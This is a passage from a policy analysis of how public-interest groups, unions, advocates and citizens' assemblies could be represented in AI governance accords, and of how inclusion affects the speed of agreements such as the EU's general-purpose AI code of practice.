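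Ireland's National Economic and Social Council has a wider membership. Since 1973 it has brought employers, unions and farmers together with senior officials to study long-term problems, and it later added community and environmental groups. Its 1986 report gave unions and employers a shared account of the country's economic crisis, which made the first Irish pact easier to negotiate. A shared account of incident data from an AI council could help in the same way, because parties that disagree about the facts will find it hard to agree on who should pay.

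Community groups in Ireland had a less encouraging experience. They joined the national pay talks in 1996, but unlike the unions, they could not call a strike and had no taxes or wages to bargain with. In 2003 the National Women's Council and the Community Platform, an alliance of anti-poverty groups, refused to endorse the new national agreement. The government excluded them from the partnership process and continued it with other groups. Representatives that can keep their seats only by agreeing fail both the independence test and the power test.

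### A public advocate with its own lawyers

Household electricity customers are even harder to organise than workers. Each has only a small sum at stake, few understand how a commission sets rates, and they can't easily stop using electricity. More than 40 US states therefore fund a public office to represent these customers.

When a utility wants to raise its rates, it must justify the increase to a state commission. The consumer advocate's office can demand the company's documents, question its witnesses, hire experts and challenge the commission's decision in court. Many states fund the office through a charge on utilities, which customers ultimately pay in their bills.

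There is fairly good evidence that these offices help customers. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller studied electricity rate cases from 1980 to 2007 and found that commissions allowed utilities lower returns in states with a consumer advocate. States that create such an office may also be tougher on utilities in other ways, so the office may not explain the whole difference. The economist Stephen Littlechild studied Florida in more detail, where the public advocate often negotiated directly with the companies. These settlements accounted for roughly three-quarters of the reductions in electricity rates, worth billions of dollars to customers.

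Florida's advocate got those settlements because the utilities knew it could fight them at a hearing instead. Customers did not elect the advocate and could not remove it. It passes the accountability test only indirectly, because elected politicians choose who runs it. Those politicians can also cut its funding if it annoys an influential company.

In California, if a private consumer organisation makes a substantial contribution to a decision, the commission can also order the utility to cover the reasonable cost of the organisation's lawyers and experts. The organisation doesn't need the utility's approval or a rich donor, but it has to find the money first and wait to be repaid.

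A public advocate would probably be the easiest substitute to adapt for AI, especially for risks that fall on everyone. The office could read evaluators' full reports under a duty of confidentiality, question developers, and appeal if the common testing body approved a model too easily. One per cent of a $100 million levy would pay for five lawyers and analysts at $200,000 each. But the advocate would need to appear before a body with legal powers, and the White House Accord has not created one.

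### Seats on a board

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria lets affected people vote on how to spend its money, which no AI arrangement does. Its board has 20 votes, ten for donors, including governments, foundations and companies, and ten for those who carry out the programmes. Of the second ten, seven are for governments, two are for non-governmental organisations from richer and poorer countries, and one is for communities living with or affected by the diseases.

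If the board can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of each side, which means seven of the ten votes on each side when everyone votes. Four votes on either side can therefore block it, so the three civil society delegations can block a decision if one government joins them.

They have used this position to change how the fund works. In 2007 the board encouraged countries to channel grants through a civil society organisation as well as a government body, and to spend money on strengthening community groups. The fund also expects affected people to sit on the national committees that apply for its grants. Each non-governmental sector must choose its own members of those committees, so the government is not supposed to pick them.

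Authorisation is still partial. Most people with malaria have never heard of the delegation that represents them, and they don't vote for its members. Some organisations that speak for affected people also receive the fund's grants, which could make them reluctant to criticise it.

An AI fund could copy the Global Fund's board votes for affected communities more easily than it could reproduce the movement behind them. By the time the Global Fund began work in 2002, people with HIV had been organising for about 20 years and had already changed how governments tested and approved drugs. No comparable movement exists among people harmed by AI, and some don't know that a model was involved in the decision that harmed them.

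Civil society groups joined the Partnership on AI without that kind of power. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 and promised company and non-company members equal representation on its board. In 2020 it launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, which is a useful piece of shared AI safety infrastructure.

The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the partnership in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, which the partnership was not going to demand of companies that sold the technology. Baidu, the partnership's only major Chinese developer, left the same year, reportedly over the cost of membership.

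Access Now's departure led to only a few critical news stories about the companies. The partnership could still publish advice, and none of its members had to do anything differently. Equal representation on a board gives affected groups little influence if the board cannot require the companies to act.

### People chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly avoids the question of which organisation should speak for the public. Organisers choose ordinary people at random, adjust the selection so the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region, and pay for experts to brief them. The members then discuss the issue over several days and make recommendations.

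Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024. Sixty randomly chosen residents met over three weekends and sent European leaders their hopes and concerns about the technology. They were far more typical of the public than the usual attendees of AI conferences, and had no careers or donors to protect. But the EU had agreed on the content of its AI Act in December 2023, before the panel first met, so their recommendations could influence only later policy.

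Even a well-timed assembly can't force a government to adopt its proposals. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention, which brought together 150 people in 2019 and 2020, "without filter". His government then dropped or weakened many of them, and when members graded its response in 2021, they gave it an average of about 3 out of 10. Ireland's assembly on abortion had much more influence because the constitution already required a referendum before any change, and two-thirds of voters in 2018 agreed with the assembly's main conclusion.

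An assembly also disbands when it finishes, so it is poorly suited to overseeing an accord that runs for years. The German-speaking region of Belgium has partly solved this problem with a permanent council of 24 people, also chosen by lot, that picks the subjects for new assemblies and follows up on the results. The regional parliament has to explain why it rejects a recommendation.

Assemblies would suit AI questions that depend more on values than on expertise, such as how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk. No union or consumer group can claim to know that. A developer might take an assembly's conclusions more seriously if the accord required it to respond publicly, but it could still reject them.

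### Refusing to supply data

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that writers, artists, scientists and ordinary users withhold new data until developers agree to terms. People who bargain alone get almost nothing, because one person's data is worth very little to a developer and anyone can copy information at almost no cost. A trusted intermediary would instead negotiate for a large group. It could ask for payment, reports on how a developer uses the data, and limits on what the resulting models may do.

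News publishers have already tried a version of this against technology platforms. In 2021 Australia passed a law that could force Google and Facebook into arbitration with publishers. The government never had to use that power, because the companies quickly signed deals that observers valued at more than A$200 million a year. In 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would not renew its deals. After Canada passed a similar law, Meta blocked news on its platforms there in August 2023, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year.

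Meta's response shows that withholding material gives its owners leverage only to the extent that the other side needs it. AI developers may need fresh news, medical records or scientific results, but they have already trained on much of the older material, and its owners can't take it back. The Australian deals also went to publishers, which are companies, and gave nothing to readers who worried about what the platforms did with personal data.

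Antitrust law is another obstacle, and Vincent and colleagues want competition authorities to create clear exceptions. American law treats freelancers as independent businesses, so those who jointly refuse to sell could face the same kind of claim as the AI companies that discussed slowing down together. With legal protection, data bargaining could work for groups whose new data is scarce and valuable, but it would do little for people who lose their jobs to models that didn't require their data.

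### The argument over reserved seats

Even if none of these substitutes is as good as a strong union, an accord could guarantee seats to public interest groups. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the classic case for this in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. When a regulator deals privately with an industry, the two can grow too close. Ayres and Braithwaite would give a public interest group access to everything the regulator sees, a place in negotiations, and the same right as the regulator to take a company to court. A company that wanted lenient treatment would then have to win over both the regulator and the group.

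A guaranteed seat also stops companies from choosing their own critics. The White House picked the guests for the lunch that produced the White House Accord, and no consumer group or union signed it. If an accord's text reserved a seat for affected groups, the other parties could not exclude them just because they expected an argument.

Opponents reply that nobody elected these organisations. Their staff may be more worried about distant catastrophes, or more hostile to technology, than the people they claim to represent. The organisations may also speak for their funders. Much of the money for civil society work on catastrophic AI risk comes from a few philanthropies, especially Coefficient Giving, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A rival developer could reasonably object if these groups held the deciding vote on its models, though their funding doesn't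 make their arguments wrong.

Ayres and Braithwaite responded to this worry by proposing that groups compete for the role. An AI accord could fill its reserved seats for three-year terms and invite rival groups to apply at the end of each term. It could require applicants to publish their donors and limit how much any one donor gives. Groups with large memberships could earn a seat by collecting signatures, much as the Massachusetts drivers did. These rules would improve authorisation and accountability, although the groups would still not represent people in the way a parliament does.

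A seat can also give a group nearly no influence. The EU pays ANEC, a consumer organisation, to take part in writing European technical standards, including those for AI. ANEC can attend meetings and comment on drafts, but only the national standards bodies vote. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found that more than half the members of the committee drafting the EU's AI standards came from companies or consultancies. One consumer expert can't read every draft that dozens of company engineers produce, let alone write alternatives.

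Public money would pay for more experts, and a right to trigger a review would give affected groups some of the power they lack. Government-approved consumer groups in Britain can send a "super-complaint" to the competition regulator, which must publish a response within 90 days. In 2018 Citizens Advice complained that companies were charging loyal customers about £4 billion a year more than new ones. The financial regulator banned the practice in home and car insurance from January 2022. That took more than three years, which is far too slow for AI, but Citizens Advice was able to start a process that the insurers could not stop, without having a vote on any board.

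An AI accord could give groups in the reserved seats a similar right. If they had evidence that an evaluator had missed a danger, they could require it to test again and publish an answer within, say, 30 days. This would make a bad audit harder to hide. To discourage frivolous requests, the accord could limit each group to two a year. The groups could not use this right to ban a model, so developers would have less reason to refuse to sign.

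Voting rules also affect how much influence public interest groups have. Suppose a board has three members each from developers, governments and public interest groups, and decides by a simple majority of five. The developers need only two officials on their side to outvote the public interest members. If each decision also needs at least one vote from every group, the public interest members can block it, but only if all three withhold their votes. No single organisation could block a decision alone, which answers part of the objection about unelected groups. Adding parties with a veto can still slow an agreement down.

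No single representative would cover every affected group. A union should hold a seat wherever AI changes its members' work, and a public advocate is better placed to handle prices, consumer harm and risks to everyone. A citizens' assembly could advise the union and the advocate on questions of value. Those two would need a real right to refuse or appeal, because the assembly's advice would have no force unless someone could act on it.

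The ratings below apply to the real cases. "Partly" means a representative passes a test indirectly, for only some of the affected people, or with another party's help.

| Representative | Authorisation | Accountability | Resources | Independence | Power to refuse or impose a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong union, for comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Sectoral bargaining, Massachusetts drivers | Partly | Partly | Not yet known | Yes | Partly |
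| Standards board, Minnesota | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes, with the state's votes |
| Standards board, California | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No, while it cannot meet |
| Australia's AI forum | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore's tripartite system | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Only with the government |
| Community groups in Ireland's partnership | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
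| US utility consumer advocates | No | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes, through hearings and courts |
| Civil society on the Global Fund's board | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, with one ally |
| Citizens' assembly on AI, Belgium | Partly | No | Yes, while it sits | Yes | No |
| News publishers' data bargaining | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Civil society in the Partnership on AI | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
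| British groups with super-complaints | No | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Partly |

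## How much inclusion slows an agreement

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord at a lunch. The European Union took more than nine months to write its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, with nearly 1,000 participants, and missed its own deadline. The number of participants may not explain all of that time, because most of them had sent in their last comments more than three months before the final text appeared.

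### Reasons to keep the group small

AI changes while people negotiate about it. A test that was hard when talks began may be useless by the time they end.

Each new party may also refuse to sign. If each party has a 90% chance of accepting a draft and all must accept it, six parties will all agree 53% of the time, nine parties 39% and 20 parties only 12%. This calculation exaggerates the problem when parties think alike, since two consumer groups will usually accept or reject the same text. But a party that could block the deal can also demand a weaker clause in return for signing.

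Some information is also too dangerous to share widely. If an evaluator finds that a model can write working attacks on hospital software, it should tell the developer and the hospitals before it tells 1,000 participants in a standards process.

### Reasons to let more people in

People who are left out of an agreement can fight it afterwards. Factory owners, who had no vote on the Bangladesh Accord's steering committee, later helped force it to hand over its work. Subscribers sued four AI developers six days after Dario Amodei called for a common slowdown. Excluded groups can also ask legislators to override a deal, and an excluded company can ignore it.

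Outsiders may also know things that insiders don't. Open-source developers see how people modify a model after release, and nurses see which of its mistakes reach patients. A test written without their input may miss the failures that matter most in practice.

Groups that are included can still challenge the outcome. Employers held three of the nine seats on Minnesota's nursing home board, but their trade associations took the board to court.

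### What theory says about size and ambition

Political scientists have mostly studied the related question of whether agreements with more members have to be weaker. In 1998 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments should start with a few committed members and admit others as they become more willing to cooperate.

*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) uses an example of 11 countries, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, to illustrate the argument that wider membership weakens an agreement. If all 11 join and a simple majority sets one limit for everyone, the sixth country gets the limit it wants. If only the first five join, the third country gets the limit it wants, which is much stricter. The result depends on every member having to accept the same limit.

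Gilligan drops that assumption and lets each country negotiate its own limit. In one of his examples, without a treaty, four countries would each emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth would emit 2. One of the four proposes the treaty.

| Pollution from | No treaty | Treaty without the heavy polluter | Treaty with the heavy polluter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
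| Each of the three similar countries | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| The heavy polluter | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| All five together | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Adding the reluctant country makes the treaty stronger. That country cuts its own pollution by only a third, but the three similar countries value this enough to accept much deeper cuts in return.

Gilligan's result depends on the assumption that the treaty fails if any invited country rejects it. In his example, the heavy polluter would be slightly better off staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts. It joins only because its refusal would leave everyone without a treaty that round. He acknowledges that real treaties usually take effect without every relevant country, so the free-riding problem returns.

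His model is also of little use for studying delay, because every country in it knows what the others want and the first proposal always succeeds. Real negotiators hide what they would accept, which can slow agreement. The economist Bård Harstad has argued that setting separate terms for each party makes delay worse, because each gains by holding out for a better deal, whereas a uniform rule removes much of the reason to wait. Letting members take on different duties may therefore make an agreement stronger but slower to reach.

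For AI, the right number of members probably depends on what the accord requires of them. Members of a common fund can pay different amounts, so its founders can invite widely. A 90-day wait before releasing a model has to be roughly the same for everyone, so a reluctant developer would push for a shorter one. Leaving that developer out would not help much, because it could release its model while the others waited.

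### How the EU wrote its code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright and, for the most advanced models, reduce serious risks. It leaves the details to a voluntary code. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the AI Office first planned to draft the code in private but changed its mind after public and political pressure.

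The office chose independent experts to lead four working groups. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists their subjects: transparency and copyright, identifying serious risks, technical safeguards, and safeguards in company governance. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set out a plan for three rounds of drafting, with two weeks for written comments after each round of meetings.

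| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Nearly 1,000 people attend the online opening meeting |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, which draws 354 written submissions |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 30 March 2025 | Written comments close |
| 2 May 2025 | The Act's deadline for the code passes |
| 10 July 2025 | The experts deliver the final text |
| 2 August 2025 | Developers' legal duties begin |
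| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains power to enforce them |

Participants did not have equal access, as model developers also got private workshops with the chairs. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that about 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops and never received the promised minutes. In the large meetings, those organisations could not speak freely or use a chat. They submitted questions through an app, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers said they could make only minor changes, and Reporters Without Borders walked out.

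The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped run the process. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while working for the AI Office. The groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025).

Companies thought they had too little influence. IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* pointed out that developers made up only about 4% of the participants, although the code was for them. Headcount is a poor measure of influence here, because a company could explain its objections to the chairs in a private workshop while most participants voted on questions in an app. But the developers had knowledge the chairs needed, so meeting them separately was reasonable. The chairs could have given other groups similar meetings from the start.

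The text changed in the companies' favour between the second and third drafts. Google and Microsoft had asked in identical wording for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. The third draft also replaced a duty to check outside datasets for copyright problems with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. The changes closely match the lobbying papers, which the campaigners had seen, though this doesn't prove that lobbying caused each one.

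Nearly a month of the delay built up before the third draft, while everybody was still taking part, and the rest came after written comments closed. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that in April the US government sent a letter opposing the code. By late June, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest text and were using the threat of not signing as leverage.

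The experts delivered the code ten weeks late. Working through so many comments must have taken some of that time, but bargaining with a handful of companies and a foreign government also took time. A smaller process would still have included those companies, so it might not have finished much sooner.

Broad participation seems to have had some effect on the result. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said he and his colleagues had secured important protections for fundamental rights and copyright in the final text, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

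### What the code has done since

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). By February 2026 the code had 29 signatories, and the AI Office set up a task force to help them apply it consistently (*GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, 2026).

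The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) promised companies that signed the code less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in another way. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the EU's AI Act, whereas refusing to sign the White House Accord would have freed it from the rules.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, about three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some requests covered safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).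 The newsletter also describes an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers say about themselves.

### Three timetables compared

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is even more inclusive than the EU process. Governments committed to it in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, a resolution established it in 2025 (Sengupta 2026, *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*), and its first meeting followed in July 2026.

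| Agreement | Parties | Months to agreement | Precision of duties | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | President Trump and six companies | Probably less than one | Low: one page of general promises | None |
| EU code of practice | 13 expert drafters, nearly 1,000 participants, 29 signatories | Nine, from the opening meeting to the final text | High: three chapters of specific measures | Voluntary, but fines for breaking the law behind it |
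| UN Global Dialogue | 193 states, with companies, academics and civil society taking part | 11 to agree its terms, then ten more to the first meeting | Almost none | None |

The estimate for the White House Accord is based on Trump's dismissal of new AI rules on 14 September, 15 days before he signed.

These cases differ in more than inclusion. The EU code was backed by a statute with a deadline and fines, and companies knew they would face rules whether or not they liked the text. The UN had to satisfy governments that disagree about whether safety should come first. The White House wanted a short document before an election. Without that law, the EU's participants might have produced something as vague as the UN's agreement. The table does show that keeping a process small is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing precise duties.

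### Delay after signing

Delays can continue after an agreement is signed. The White House Accord left its minimum standards for later, giving companies four months from the signing, until 31 January 2027, to put them in place. The EU settled most details first, but then gave developers of new models a year before enforcement and developers of existing models two years.

Excluding people can cause delays later. Suppose that leaving out a group saves four months of drafting but raises the chance of a 12-month dispute from 20% to 60%. The extra risk adds 4.8 months on average, so exclusion is slower overall. If the chance rises only to 50%, the average added delay is 3.6 months and exclusion is slightly faster. Leaving people out saves time only if the months saved exceed the added chance of a dispute multiplied by how long the dispute would hold up the work.

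The federal framework for reviewing models before release was an attempt to gain speed by including fewer parties. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, estimates that officials spent about eight weeks on it after Trump's order of 2 June, without published criteria. In August, officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that people in the industry worried other developers would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

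Opposition grew within weeks. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to enforce its request for information about the framework. On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. They included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Center for American Progress.

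In its letter, which ARI helped to lead, the coalition accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the rules for national security. But it argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could help them capture the process and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. It also pointed out that Congress was trying to write its own rules without seeing the administration's. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

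Neither the lawsuit nor the letter appears to have stopped the reviews, so the administration gained time. But it lost trust and possibly the participation of smaller developers, which matters a great deal in a voluntary system.

Much of this problem was avoidable. De Mooy notes that export controls have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly publish which capabilities trigger a review and keep the tests secret. Developers would then know whether the framework applied to them without learning how to cheat on the tests.

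### A small start with a date for opening

An accord could begin with a few members and commit them to admitting others. For example, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could launch their planned Standards Authority alone, but write into its founding text that other developers and affected groups would take seats six months later. The text would have to fix the number of seats and the conditions for entry, because otherwise the founders could keep delaying their admission.

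New members of an AI accord should be able to reopen decisions about seats and payments after they join, while the existing safety tests stay in force. The EU code lets any developer sign later, but late signatories must accept a text that others wrote.

*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, raises the possibility that a body that works by consensus becomes less effective as it gains members, even if its original size caused no problems. The founders should therefore settle the voting rules before admitting more members.

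### Interim rules that expire

Temporary rules let a small group act quickly without deciding everything permanently. The EU code is a stopgap until Europe's technical standards are ready, which is expected in August 2027 or later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. But delays are common. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has already postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027.

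A company that dislikes an interim rule may also try to stall until the rule lapses. An accord could prevent this by keeping the old tests in force after the expiry date but barring the founders from changing them until the new members are seated. The founders would then have a reason to finish on time, because their tests would soon be out of date.

### Separate bodies for technical and political questions

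Experts can update a biological risk test in a few weeks if they don't also have to decide how much risk the public should accept. Affected groups and elected governments need to be involved in that decision. In the EU drafting, the chairs had to settle both technical and political questions. For example, whether illegal discrimination belongs on a mandatory list is mostly a political choice, but it came up during a technical process.

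Separate advisory bodies save time only if they are set up before decisions have to be made. The EU now has several for its AI rules. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, the Advisory Forum brings together companies and civil society, and the AI Board represents governments. Uuk reports that the forum elected one co-chair from companies and one from civil society in November 2026. That was only its second meeting, more than two years after the AI Act entered into force. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) shows that the Scientific Panel first met shortly before enforcement began.

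### Majority voting

The voting rule can matter more than the number of parties. In the earlier example, nine parties that each had a 90% chance of accepting a draft would all agree only 39% of the time. If six votes were enough, the draft would pass 99% of the time. With 20 parties and a two-thirds rule, it would pass even more often.

Gilligan points out that a country that loses a vote over a treaty can refuse to sign, whereas a region that loses a vote in a national parliament still has to obey the law. The first agreement will therefore usually need the consent of everyone it binds. Majority voting is more useful for changing the rules after the parties have joined, especially if they would lose something by leaving.

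### Paying people to take part

A fast process can unintentionally exclude people. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the EU's openness but found the pace and the required technical knowledge to be barriers. Many civil society organisations had only one or two people to follow the whole process. International meetings add travel costs, and Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) acknowledges that these meetings, including Partnership on AI's own, tend to take place in expensive cities.

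Money would solve much of this. It would cost an accord €3 million to pay 20 organisations to employ two specialists each for nine months, at €100,000 a year per person. The specialists could read a long draft and respond within two weeks, so the organisers would not have to choose between keeping the deadline and hearing from these organisations.
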